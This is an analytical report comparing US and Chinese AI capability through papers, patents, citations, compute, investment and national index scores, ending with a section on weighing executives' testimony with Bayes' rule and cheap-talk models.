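China also leads in citations, but by less than it leads in number of papers. Papers from China received 20.6% of all citations to AI papers in 2024, compared with 19.5% for Europe and 12.6% for the United States. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives 1.7 for the United States and 1.2 for China, so the average American paper received about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. This figure is rough because papers not assigned to a country may differ from the others.

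The United States moves ahead of China when only the most-cited papers are counted. Stanford HAI narrows the 150 most-cited papers from each year to 100 after a review. For 2024, 46 of the 100 had an author in the United States and 41 had one in China. For 2021, the figures were 64 and 33.

This narrow American lead may depend on Stanford HAI's choice to list Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers. Some of those papers may have mainland co-authors and already be among China's 41. If six or more have none, China and Hong Kong together lead the United States. The 2024 list will also change as newer papers collect citations.

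### Research that companies keep secret

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But companies working without university partners wrote only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. OpenAI released more notable models in 2025 than any other organisation, yet it is missing from Stanford HAI's chart of 15 organisations with highly cited papers, as are Anthropic and DeepSeek. The chart includes several universities that train no frontier models.

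Secrecy probably hides more American than Chinese research, because Chinese developers often publish a technical report along with a model's weights. If OpenAI finds a better training method and tells no one, the American paper count doesn't change. If DeepSeek later finds the same method and publishes it, China gains a paper and perhaps thousands of citations. Companies' decisions about whether to publish also affect the American total more, because companies write about a quarter of American AI papers and 18% of Chinese ones.

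A declining American share of papers could therefore accompany a growing American lead, if companies become more secretive as their research becomes more valuable.

### What counts as an AI patent

Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, so analysts have to identify AI patents themselves. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* combines the technical codes that offices assign to each patent with a list of AI keywords. Stanford HAI also uses both, and machine-translates the titles and abstracts of foreign patents before searching them.

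The choice of method can change the count of AI patents tenfold. In a comparison of four methods on patents from 1990 to 2019, the narrowest identified 54,000 AI patents and the broadest identified 595,000. Together, the four methods identified 732,000 different patents, but only 1.37% of those appeared in all four sets.

Most AI patents protect uses of AI rather than ways to build stronger models. Stanford HAI's examples include a Chinese patent on dividing computing resources among a cluster's services and an American one on mapping natural hazards. Both use machine learning, but neither would help a company train a better chatbot.

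### Filings, grants and families

A filing is an application, and a grant is a patent that an office has approved. Filings are more recent, but anyone can file a worthless application. Grants exclude applications that examiners reject, but they can come years after filing.

Companies often patent one invention in several countries, so analysts group those patents into a family and count it once. WIPO bases each family on its first filing. For its 2026 report, it used only foreign-oriented families, in which the applicant also sought protection abroad. This removes many minor inventions, because few applicants pay for foreign protection unless they expect an invention to earn money. But it also removes valuable patents from companies that sell only at home, which probably affects China more than the US.

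Stanford HAI counts granted patent families and credits each to the country whose office granted the first patent. A Huawei invention that receives its first patent in the United States counts as American. If a company applies in both countries at once, the credit goes to the country whose office grants the patent faster.

By this method, patent offices worldwide granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, including about 98,000 in China and 16,000 in the United States. China granted about six times as many as the United States in total, and about 1.5 times as many per person.

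The standard American patent, called a utility patent, is equivalent to a Chinese invention patent. China's "utility models" have a similar name, but they cover smaller improvements and don't go through a full examination, so a Chinese patent count that includes them is not comparable with a count of American grants.

The patent records are also more complete for some countries than for others. Science-Metrix's *Patent and trademark indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026), the methods report for an official American survey of science, lists national patent offices with known gaps in PATSTAT, the European database that Stanford HAI uses.

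### A language model for finding AI patents

In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the count by training a language model to recognise AI patents. They started with PatentSBERTa, a small model that other researchers had trained on patent texts, and trained it further on examples that the US patent office had labelled as AI or not AI in eight subfields, such as machine learning, vision and speech. They dropped one subfield, evolutionary computation, because it had too few examples. They applied the model to patents that the US office granted from 1976 to 2023 and the Chinese office from 2010 to 2023.

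They kept a fifth of the labelled patents for testing. Of the patents the model marked as AI, 97.0% were AI patents (its precision), and it found 91.3% of the AI patents in the test set (its recall). They compare this with 40.5% precision and 37.5% recall for an earlier model from the US patent office.

That comparison greatly exaggerates the improvement, because the two models were tested on different patents. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) explain in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* that the patent office deliberately picked labelled non-AI examples far removed from any AI patent, which makes them easy to recognise. Fang and colleagues tested their model on these clear cases. The 40.5% came from a random sample of other patents, including borderline ones, on which even the office's own examiners reached a precision of only 34.8%.

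A fairer comparison is with the patent office's updated model, which Pairolero and colleagues tested on held-out training data with some borderline cases mixed in. On a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, it reached 0.87 for machine learning and 0.78 for vision. The model from Fang and colleagues reached 0.98 and 0.95 on its easier test. Fang's model is probably better, but by much less than the gap between 97% and 40.5%.

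The authors ran two further checks on patents that only one of the models had marked as AI. The first check used citations:

R(A→B) = share of group A's outside citations that go to group B ÷ group B's share of all patents outside A

A value above 1 means that patents in A cite patents in B more often than chance would predict. The final measure averages the values for A citing B and B citing A. The core group consisted of patents that both models had marked as AI. Patents that only the new model had marked had closer citation links to this group than patents that only the old model had marked. The second check compared vocabulary and gave the same result in every subfield except natural language processing.

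They repeated both checks between Chinese and American patents, using English versions of the Chinese abstracts. Chinese patents that the model marked as AI had much closer citation links to American AI patents, and more similar vocabulary, than other Chinese patents did. This is good evidence that the model can identify Chinese AI patents. But they did not test it on hand-labelled Chinese patents, so its error rate on Chinese patents is unknown.

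### How China caught up

In 2014, AI patents made up 3% of all patents granted in China and 15% of those granted in the United States. By 2023 the shares were almost equal, at 20.5% and 21.2%. The Chinese patent office has granted more AI patents than the American one every year since 2020. In 2023 it granted 183,302, compared with 48,197 in the United States.

China led the US in AI patents by nearly four to one, but it had the same lead in patents of all kinds. The raw count therefore reflects how much China patents more than how much it concentrates on AI.

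The patent totals for 2010 to 2023 are almost identical, at 659,504 for the American office and 651,629 for the Chinese one. China's lead is recent, so it appears in a count of one recent year's patents but not in the total since 2010.

These numbers are also far higher than Stanford HAI's. Fang and colleagues found about 231,000 AI patents from the two offices in 2023, while Stanford HAI's figures work out to about 121,000 worldwide. Part of the difference is that Stanford HAI counts each patent family once, and the study's broader definition of AI probably explains much of the rest. The largest subfield in the study is planning, which covers systems that form a plan to reach a goal. Pairolero and colleagues note that examiners struggle to separate it from ordinary control software.

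In natural language processing, the subfield closest to chatbots, American patent grants peaked at 7,930 in 2020 and then declined, while Chinese grants rose sharply. The American decline came while American companies were building the first successful chatbots. Patents granted in those years came from applications filed earlier, and companies may have preferred to keep their best methods secret.

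### Firms, universities and cities

The ten largest holders of AI patents from the US patent office are IBM, Microsoft, Canon, Google, Samsung, Sony, Amazon, Intel, Fujitsu and Toshiba. Half of them are Japanese or South Korean. Because the study counts patents by the office that granted them, its "American" total includes many foreign inventions.

The Chinese top ten consists of Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, the state-owned power company State Grid and five universities. None of the specialist companies behind today's leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot, is in the top ten for either office in any subfield.

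The authors' figures suggest that AI patenting is spreading geographically faster in China than in the United States, but is still more concentrated in its original centres. They identified the ten places in each country with the most early AI patents, then measured the share of new patents from everywhere else. In China that share doubled from about 13% to 26%. In the United States it was already 48% in 2010 and has hardly changed since. The figures therefore don't support the authors' description of Chinese patenting as "more geographically diffuse", although the comparison is imperfect because the study uses commuting areas in one country and administrative districts in the other.

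### Subsidies and market value

Critics of China's patent totals say that subsidies and official targets have filled them with low-quality inventions. If a local government pays more for a patent than it costs to obtain, a company or university can profit from patenting something useless. Managers who have to meet a patent target have a similar incentive. Patent examiners reject some of these applications, but an invention can be new enough to patent and still have no commercial value.

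Fang and colleagues tested this criticism by measuring how much a company's shares rose, beyond what the market would predict, in the days around a patent's announcement. In both countries, investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents in all seven subfields. The average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one, which the authors attribute to differences in the size of the markets and companies.

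This is weaker evidence against the critics than it looks. The test compares Chinese AI patents with other Chinese patents, so if subsidies have lowered the quality of both, AI patents can still come out ahead. It also covers only companies listed on a stock exchange, which leaves out unlisted companies and universities. Critics worry most about universities and state-owned enterprises.

For those groups the authors used citations instead. Chinese private companies' citations score 0.467 for patents from other private companies, 0.321 for those from state-owned companies, and 0.212 for those from universities and research institutes. The authors add the last two scores to get 0.533, and report that private companies cite patents from universities and state-owned companies more than those from other private companies. Adding the scores is a mistake because each one already adjusts for how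 many patents that group holds. Chinese private companies prefer the patents of other private companies, but they also use state-sector patents, so those patents are not all worthless.

No study considered here measures how many Chinese AI patents exist only because of subsidies. The share-price result suggests that most patents held by large listed companies are genuine, but the other patents remain open to doubt.

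### When citations reverse the ranking

The United States leads in forward citations, which are references that later patents make to an earlier one. American patents received 51.9% of the forward citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%.

| Measure | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Citations to AI papers (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
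| Papers among the 100 most cited (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| AI patents granted (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| AI patents granted (Fang and colleagues) | 2023 | 48,197 | 183,302 |
| AI patents granted (Fang and colleagues) | 2010–2023 | 659,504 | 651,629 |
| Forward citations to AI patents (Stanford HAI) | 2010–2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% |
| AI patents with at least one citation after ten years (Stanford HAI) | Granted since 2010 | 81% | 56% |

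An American AI patent probably attracts between 1.7 and 11 times as many citations as a Chinese one. The higher figure comes from comparing each country's share of citations with its share of patents, as Stanford HAI does for the United States, whose share of patents was 12.1% in 2024. This probably overstates the ratio, because the citations cover 15 years of patents while the patent shares cover only 2024, when China's was at its highest. The lower figure uses the count of Fang and colleagues, by which the American and Chinese patent offices granted nearly the same number of AI patents from 2010 to 2023. Stanford HAI's narrower definition of an AI patent would give a higher ratio over those years, because more of the patents it counts are recent Chinese ones.

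Age also favours the United States, because more of its patents are old and have had time to attract citations. The last row of the table largely avoids this problem, because Stanford HAI adjusts for how long each patent has been available to cite. It estimates that 19% of American AI patents have no citation after ten years, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. If those rates hold for patents from 2024, about 55,000 Chinese patents and 13,000 American ones will be cited within ten years. China stays well ahead on this measure, so counting citations does not always reverse the ranking.

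Citation habits also differ between the two offices. American applicants must disclose the relevant earlier inventions they know about, so their reference lists are long, and inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country. The resulting long lists of mostly American patents raise the American share regardless of the inventions' quality. Science-Metrix normalises citations on the citing side, giving each reference less weight when it comes from a long list.

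The same habits explain why two sources seem to disagree about which country depends more on the other's work. Stanford HAI reports that American patents often cite Chinese ones, while Chinese patents cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese inventors depend more on American work than the reverse. Suppose an American patent lists 30 references, three of them Chinese, and a Chinese patent lists five, two of them American. The American patent has more foreign references, but they make up 10% of its list, compared with 40% for the Chinese one. Fang and colleagues' measure is better for judging dependence because it counts foreign citations relative to domestic ones and adjusts for the number of patents available in each country.

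### Where researchers work and move

Stanford HAI takes its figures on researchers from Zeki, a company that tracks people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models. Zeki found 220,520 of them in the United States in 2025, more than four times as many as in India, which came second. Zeki's dataset does not cover China, so it can't support Stanford HAI's conclusion that the United States has more AI talent than any other country.

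For the same reason, the dataset can't show how many Chinese graduates work in American laboratories or how many have returned to China. To find out, an analyst would have to follow individual authors in both countries from their first degree to their current employer. The choice of authors would matter as much as the choice of papers does, since a list of everyone who has published on AI could favour China and a list of the most-cited authors could favour the United States.

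The best-known figure on movement is an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, including an 80% fall in the latest year. This figure appears to measure net flow (arrivals minus departures), so it could fall because fewer people come or because more people leave. It does not measure how many of them came from China or went there.

The net flow into the United States is also small. Stanford HAI puts it at 26.0 in 2025, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022. These seem to be monthly averages, which would make the net gain about 310 people in 2025 and 3,900 in 2022. Even the 2022 gain would be less than 2% of the researchers Zeki counted in the United States in 2025.

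Part of the latest fall may come from late reporting. Zeki relies on online career profiles, which people often update months after changing jobs. Until they do, Zeki assumes they are still in their last known country. This hides recent arrivals and departures and pushes the newest net flow towards zero, so the 2025 figure may rise as people update their profiles.

Delays are longer for papers and patents. Stanford HAI's data were more than 15 months old when published, and the data in the study by Fang and colleagues ended a year earlier. Most AI patents receive their first citation two to three years after publication, so citation counts for 2024 patents will not be very informative before 2027. China's measured capability lag is usually four to eight months, shorter than the delay in any of these counts.

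## How well inputs predict capability, and what national index scores add

Compute, papers, patents, researchers and money all go into making AI models, but each is evidence about the capability gap only if it tracks the gap that tests measure. The checks for each input are whether the country ahead on it is also ahead in capability, whether it indicates roughly the right size of gap, and whether it changes before capability does, which it must do to be useful for forecasting.

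Predictions from inputs can be checked against a fairly clear outcome. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the ECI from 2023 to January 2026 was American, and most estimates put China's recent lag at four to eight months.

| Input | Names the US as leader? | Right size? | Moves first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, except in CAICT's count | Too large, by about double | Yes, by a few months |
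| AI papers | No | Cannot be converted | Unclear, and counts arrive late |
| 100 most-cited papers | Yes, narrowly | Cannot be converted | No, citations take years |
| AI patents granted | No | Cannot be converted | Unclear, and counts arrive late |
| Citations to AI patents | Yes | Cannot be converted | No, citations take years |
| Researchers | No comparable data for China | – | – |
| Private investment | Yes | Cannot be converted | Not so far |

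Private investment is the most lopsided indicator. The 2026 AI Index puts it at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, according to Lee, in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The figures leave out much Chinese state funding and what companies in both countries spend from their own revenue. Counting that money would still leave the United States ahead, since China would need more than $270 billion in uncounted money to draw level, but it could change the ratio much more. An extra $28 billion for China would cut the ratio from about 23 to 1 to about 7 to 1, close to the ratio in compute.

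The investment ratio has also moved differently from capability. It rose from about nine in 2023 to nearly 12 in 2024 and 23 in 2025, while the lag on the ECI fell from a peak of 14 months in May 2024 to about five for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Investment may take a year or two to produce better models, in which case the lag should grow in 2026 or 2027. The estimates from late 2026 don't show this yet.

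These checks are all easy to pass, because there are only two countries and a few years of data. An indicator picked at random has an even chance of ranking the United States first, and because the leader never changed, the first check amounts to a single observation. The third is almost as weak. Chinese papers and patents rose in the 2010s, before Chinese models came close to American ones, but so did China's electricity output and almost anything else that grew with its economy, so the timing is little evidence that papers and patents in particular gave early warning.

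### Compute across companies and models

There is much more data on individual models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after a correction for guessing. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures each company's own methods. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

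Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and about 45% among those from major developers. The paper's better-known figure is for the frontier, where it says compute explains 80–90% of performance. From this, the paper concludes that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

The 80–90% figure comes from splitting the predicted scores of two top models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, into their components, so it doesn't show how well compute predicts which of two frontier models is better. It also relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the later Grok 4. If that estimate were ten times too high, compute would still be the largest factor, but it would account for 2.1 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds between the two models, instead of more than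 the whole rise.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, which now make up the frontier. In a rough check using Epoch AI's January 2026 data, the logarithm of training compute explains only about 17% of the variation in ECI across 13 reasoning and non-reasoning models released in 2025. xAI's Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek R1 and scored slightly lower, though R1 is a reasoning model and this version of Grok 3 isn't. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gained almost six points between its April and July versions with no change in its estimated compute. Errors in the American compute estimates probably weaken the relationship, but they can't explain the Qwen result.

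Compute predicts capability much better when the training recipe stays the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, treated capability as rising linearly with the logarithm of compute across three generations of Meta's Llama models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measured capability by the length of task a model can complete, and found a roughly straight line within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families over about four orders of magnitude. So compute is a good guide to what one developer would gain from a bigger training run, but a poor guide to the difference between two developers with different recipes, which is the comparison needed to estimate the US-China gap.

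Better estimates of algorithmic progress only partly correct the lag predicted from compute. The compute-to-lag formula gave 16 months for Kimi K2 Thinking, counting from its release and assuming algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Ho and colleagues put the rate at six times, which shortens the predicted lag to 13 months. Their full range, from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, gives lags from 27 months down to nine, all longer than the measured lag of seven months.

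Greater Chinese efficiency would close the remaining difference, but the evidence that Chinese developers are more efficient is mixed. Mertens and colleagues measure each developer's efficiency as a multiple of what small developers get from the same compute. The multiple is 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft. The study's coefficients imply multiples of about 7 for Alibaba's Qwen, 10 for OpenAI and 23 for the Chinese company 01.AI. Qwen and 01.AI fall within the range of the major American developers in the study, while DeepSeek falls below all of them. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are very uncertain, and the data end too early to include most of the Chinese models that have since impressed people.

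Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* supports its case for efficiency with DeepSeek's V3.2, which it says nearly matches GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and agentic tasks despite likely having far less compute. V3.2 was efficient, but the comparison overstates its performance. It scored five points below GPT-5 and nine below Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI.

A company's total research compute might predict capability better than the compute in one training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* covers OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the spending outside final training runs pays for experiments, which Epoch AI considers one of the efficiency advantages of compute-rich companies. Epoch AI matches each company's spending with the models that company released one quarter later, because the spending comes several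 months before a release. Research compute could therefore help predict capability a few months ahead if more companies disclosed it.

### How a composite score works

National indices combine several inputs into one score by choosing indicators, putting them on a common scale, giving each a weight, and adding them up. Each step involves a judgement that can change the result.

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is the best-documented example. In the edition described by Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, it combines 42 indicators for 36 countries, grouped into eight "pillars" such as research, economy and public opinion. It puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

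score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The formula makes each country's score depend on the leader. In 2023, private investment was $7.8 billion in China and $67.2 billion in the US, which gives China a score of about 12 if the lowest country is close to zero. By 2025, Chinese investment had grown by 60%, but American investment had more than quadrupled, so the same formula gives China a score of about 4.

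Missing data can also affect a score, because the tool assigns a country the median value for any indicator without data. LinkedIn supplies four of the ten economic indicators and closed its last Chinese app in 2023, so some of China's values may just be the median.

Four senior members of the AI Index team set the default weights. They considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave both a lower weight because the data covered some countries poorly. Users can change the weights with sliders.

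Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, use fixed upper and lower anchors instead, so one country's score doesn't fall when another improves. This makes change over time easier to track, but the scores depend on the anchors, which the paper doesn't list.

A third index, from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China working with Peking University, covers 46 countries with 41 indicators, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (Liu Yin 刘垠, 2026). The newer Vibrancy scores in the table come from Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*.

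| Index | Year of data | US | China | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yin | Mostly 2023–2024 | 68.1 | 59.4 | 8.7 |
| Chinese institute | 2025 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 18.0 |
| Vibrancy Tool, 2024 edition | 2023 | 70.1 | 40.2 | 29.9 |
| Vibrancy Tool, 2025 edition | 2024 | 78.6 | 37.0 | 41.7 |

All three indices put the United States first, but they differ on the direction of change. Between 2023 and 2024, the American lead grew by 12 points on Stanford's index and shrank by two on the Chinese one. Part of the growth may come from a change of indicators, since *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a "streamlined" set. On the Chinese index, the lead shrank by another two points in 2025. Liu reports that the indicators on which China gained most included patents per person and open-source activity, while the gap in venture investment widened.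 Patents wrongly suggest that China leads in capability, so a narrowing that relies on them is weak evidence that Chinese models are catching up.

### Changing the weights

Li and Yin's index is small enough to recalculate. The table shows how many points each dimension adds to a country's total. A perfect score on a dimension would add that dimension's full weight.

| Dimension | Weight | US | China | US lead |
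|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| Education and talent | 15 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| AI for science | 10 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 | −2.9 |

Policy and governance accounts for about 40% of the American lead, more than technical performance does. Li and Yin justify the American score partly by the growth of federal and state action on AI legislation, but more legislation doesn't make a country's models more capable.

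China leads only on social impact, which covers the use of AI in daily life and for which the paper also cites industrial robots. Dividing points by weight gives China 70 out of 100 on this dimension and the United States 41. On the other six together, the averages are 58.2 for China and 71.2 for the United States. If social impact has weight w and the other six share the rest in their present proportions, then:

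US score = 41w + 71.2(1 − w)

China's score = 70w + 58.2(1 − w)

The United States and China score equally when w is about 0.31, and China ranks first above that. With all seven dimensions weighted equally, the United States leads by 7.7 points. Without policy and governance it leads by 5.7, and on technical performance alone by 19.5. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, since reversing it this way means tripling the weight of one dimension, but the size of the lead depends on which dimensions are included and how they are weighted.

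Stanford's index changes more when it is calculated per person, with Luxembourg first at 46.8, Singapore second at 43.7 and the United States third at 27.3. Even without that adjustment, Luxembourg scores 26.3 on the economic sub-index, just behind China's 27.1, because several of its indicators are rates, such as the share of workers with AI skills.

### Why index points do not convert into months

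Measuring a lag in months requires a scale on which a given level means the same thing at different dates, and the ECI roughly provides one. Its absolute values are arbitrary, as Epoch AI explains, but each value corresponds to an expected score on every benchmark in the index. A single index works because benchmark results tend to rise and fall together. Ho and colleagues found that a single ability number explained, on average, 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results. Because the frontier has risen steadily since September 2024, analysts can convert a gap in points into a lag in months.

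The components of a national index don't necessarily move together. China is far ahead of the US in patents and far behind in investment, and countries with very different strengths could have the same total of 59.4. The weights also imply trade-offs that don't plausibly describe how models improve. In Li and Yin's index, a ten-point rise in social impact offsets a five-point fall in research and development.

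One could still look up the year in which the United States first reached China's current score. On Stanford's index, that year would mean little because the highest and lowest country scores reset the scale every year. The index also puts China ahead of the United States in 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Fixing the scale's endpoints would keep it from changing, but the earlier American total would still be made up of different component scores than China's current total.

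The best defence of these indices is that they aren't meant to measure a country's best model. Fattorini and colleagues define vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI within a country. Luxembourg's first place is a reasonable description of how much AI activity a small, rich country has per resident, though it would be absurd as a ranking of capability. Even Li and Yin's technical dimension seems to measure something broader than the best model. East China scores 71.7 out of 100 on it and China as a whole about 66.5, even though a country's best model can't be worse than the best one from any of its regions.

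This defence is sound, but it rules out citing the scores as estimates of the capability gap. A capacity score might still predict which country will have better models a few years later. Testing that would require a long series of scores based on the same indicators. Those indicators would have to exclude current model performance, since otherwise the test would partly be using model performance to predict model performance. For a forecast today, compute is better. It overstates the lag, but analysts can see by how much and correct for it, which they cannot do with a total that also includes social media sentiment and internet speed.

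## When a statement by an interested party counts as evidence

Most testimony about unreleased models comes from people inside the companies, who usually have a stake in what listeners conclude. Their statements can still be good evidence, but only when the speaker would have been less likely to make the statement if it were false.

Bayes' rule turns that condition into arithmetic:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

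A 50% chance means odds of 1, and the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

Two examples with invented numbers show how a speaker's interests affect the weight of a statement. In the first, an American executive who wants investors to see a large lead says that China is more than six months behind. The executive would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false, a ratio of 1.125, so a listener who thought the claim 50% likely should move to 53%. In the second, the head of a Chinese developer, who wants customers to think the gap has closed, says the same thing. The probability of that is 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, a ratio of 10, so the listener should move from 50% to 91%.

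It would take about 20 independent self-serving claims, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, to equal that one admission. Claims from executives who read the same reports and answer to the same investors are not independent.

A claim with a ratio near 1 is weak evidence because the listener would probably have heard it whether or not it was true. The American executive may still sincerely believe in the six-month lead, and may even be right.

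For the same reason, the executive's silence can be stronger evidence than the claim. The probability that the executive doesn't make the claim is 0.1 if China is more than six months behind and 0.2 if it isn't. If the executive has the chance to claim a long lead and doesn't, the odds that China is more than six months behind are therefore halved, and a listener who put the probability at 50% should lower it to 33%.

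The factor of 10 for the Chinese admission holds only if the listener has read the speaker's motives correctly. A Chinese executive who admits to being far behind may be asking Beijing for money, or trying to persuade Washington that Chinese AI is no threat. If there is a 10% chance that the admission serves the speaker, and in that case the probabilities are the same as for the American boast, the ratio falls to 4.3. At a 30% chance, it falls to about 2.3. Such doubts will be common, since companies and officials can benefit from claiming either a long or a short lag.

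### How much a biased speaker can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it, and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from such a statement when the speaker knows more but has different interests.

In the simplest version of their model, the truth t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker knows t. The listener wants an estimate equal to t, but the speaker wants that estimate to be t + b, where b is the speaker's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the listener's estimate and the one they want.

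A listener who knows the speaker's bias, b, cannot correct for it by subtracting b. If the listener subtracted b from every claim, the speaker would add 2b, the listener would then have to subtract 2b, and so on. The speaker therefore cannot credibly give an exact figure but can credibly say which of several intervals contains the truth.

The boundaries of those intervals follow from one condition. A speaker whose t lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side, since otherwise speakers close to the boundary would send the wrong one. The listener responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval, so t + b must lie halfway between two neighbouring midpoints. That makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length x, their lengths add up to 1:

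Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The length x has to be positive, so N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so at most two messages are possible. With two messages, the lower interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3.

Suppose the American lead is between 0 and 12 months, and a speaker wants it to seem 1.2 months larger than it is. Even if the speaker knows the exact lead, the only credible messages are "under 3.6 months" and "over 3.6 months". The listener responds by estimating the midpoints of those ranges, 1.8 and 7.8 months. A speaker who knows that the lead is exactly 3.6 months wants the listener to believe 4.8, which is three months from either estimate, and so has no reason to prefer one message over the other.

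Even these two messages reduce the listener's typical error from about 3.5 months to 2.1. The message that goes against the speaker's bias, "under 3.6 months", is more informative because it covers 30% of the scale, compared with 70% for "over 3.6 months".

The number of messages falls quickly as the bias grows. A speaker with a bias of less than half a month can convey at least four distinct levels, but one with a bias of three months or more can convey nothing. The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024) add that the listener ignoring everything is always a possible outcome, and is the only possible outcome if the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. This applies to a chief executive who always wants investors to believe the lead is as large as possible, rather than slightly larger than it is.

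Real speakers may convey more information than the model suggests, because it assumes that they lose nothing by lying and that the listener knows their bias exactly. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) summarises work that relaxes these assumptions. If speakers lose something by lying and there is no upper limit to what they can claim, their messages can reveal the truth completely. Everyone exaggerates, but a sophisticated listener can work out by how much and correct for it. If the listener is unsure of the bias, an unbiased speaker can report low values exactly, since a speaker who wanted a high estimate would not report them.

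### Checkable facts and silence

Some facts can be checked, such as the score of a released model. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) and work by Sanford Grossman in the same year began the study of speakers who can withhold such facts but cannot lie about them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this approach as the main alternative to the cheap-talk model.

Suppose five developers have scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on some test, and each decides whether to publish. If none did, an outsider would guess the average, 60, for each. The developers with 80 and 100 would therefore publish. That leaves 20, 40 and 60 unpublished, with an average of 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The average then falls to 30, and the developer with 40 publishes. Only the lowest score stays unpublished, and outsiders can infer it from the developer's decision not to publish.

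This chain of reasoning fails if outsiders don't know whether a developer has a score to publish, because they then can't tell developers with bad scores from those that never ran the test. It also fails if a developer has reasons to keep even an excellent result secret, as it may to avoid alerting competitors or revealing a security risk. Silence about unreleased models is therefore weak evidence, since outsiders often don't know whether a model exists and its developer has good reasons to say nothing.

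A developer's silence about a released model is more informative. Most large developers can run a public cyber benchmark, so when Moonshot published no cyber results for Kimi K3, readers had reason to suspect the weakness that government testers found a week later.

### What makes testimony stronger

Executives are worth listening to mainly because they have private knowledge. An American executive may know how a model performs months before its release, when no outsider can measure it. But the same executive probably knows little about what Chinese companies are keeping back, so a claim to be "a year ahead" combines private knowledge of one side with a guess about the other. A statement such as "Our unreleased model scores 80% on this benchmark" is narrower but much better evidence.

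A claim about an unreleased model's score is stronger evidence if the speaker also gives a release date. Listeners will soon be able to check the score, so the speaker has more to lose by exaggerating. A phrase such as "well ahead" is too vague for any later result to contradict.

The US federal rules of evidence normally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for statements against interest. The original speaker must be unavailable, and the statement must have been so damaging to them that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In Williamson v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court limited the exception to the damaging parts of a statement, so it does not cover whatever else the speaker said at the time.

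The same limit is useful outside court. Suppose an American executive says that Chinese models are only three months behind and that Congress should therefore tighten chip controls. The claim about the gap supports the request for tighter controls, even though it sounds like an admission. If the executive also mentions that a Chinese model beat the company's own on an internal test, that statement probably deserves more weight, though it may also help the request.

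Several speakers can be more informative than one. *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2018) notes that two speakers with identical information can be enough for full disclosure, even when lying carries no direct penalty. If the listener asks them separately, any disagreement shows that at least one is not telling the truth, which can deter both from lying. Full disclosure is only a theoretical possibility, and it fails if the speakers agree on a story beforehand.

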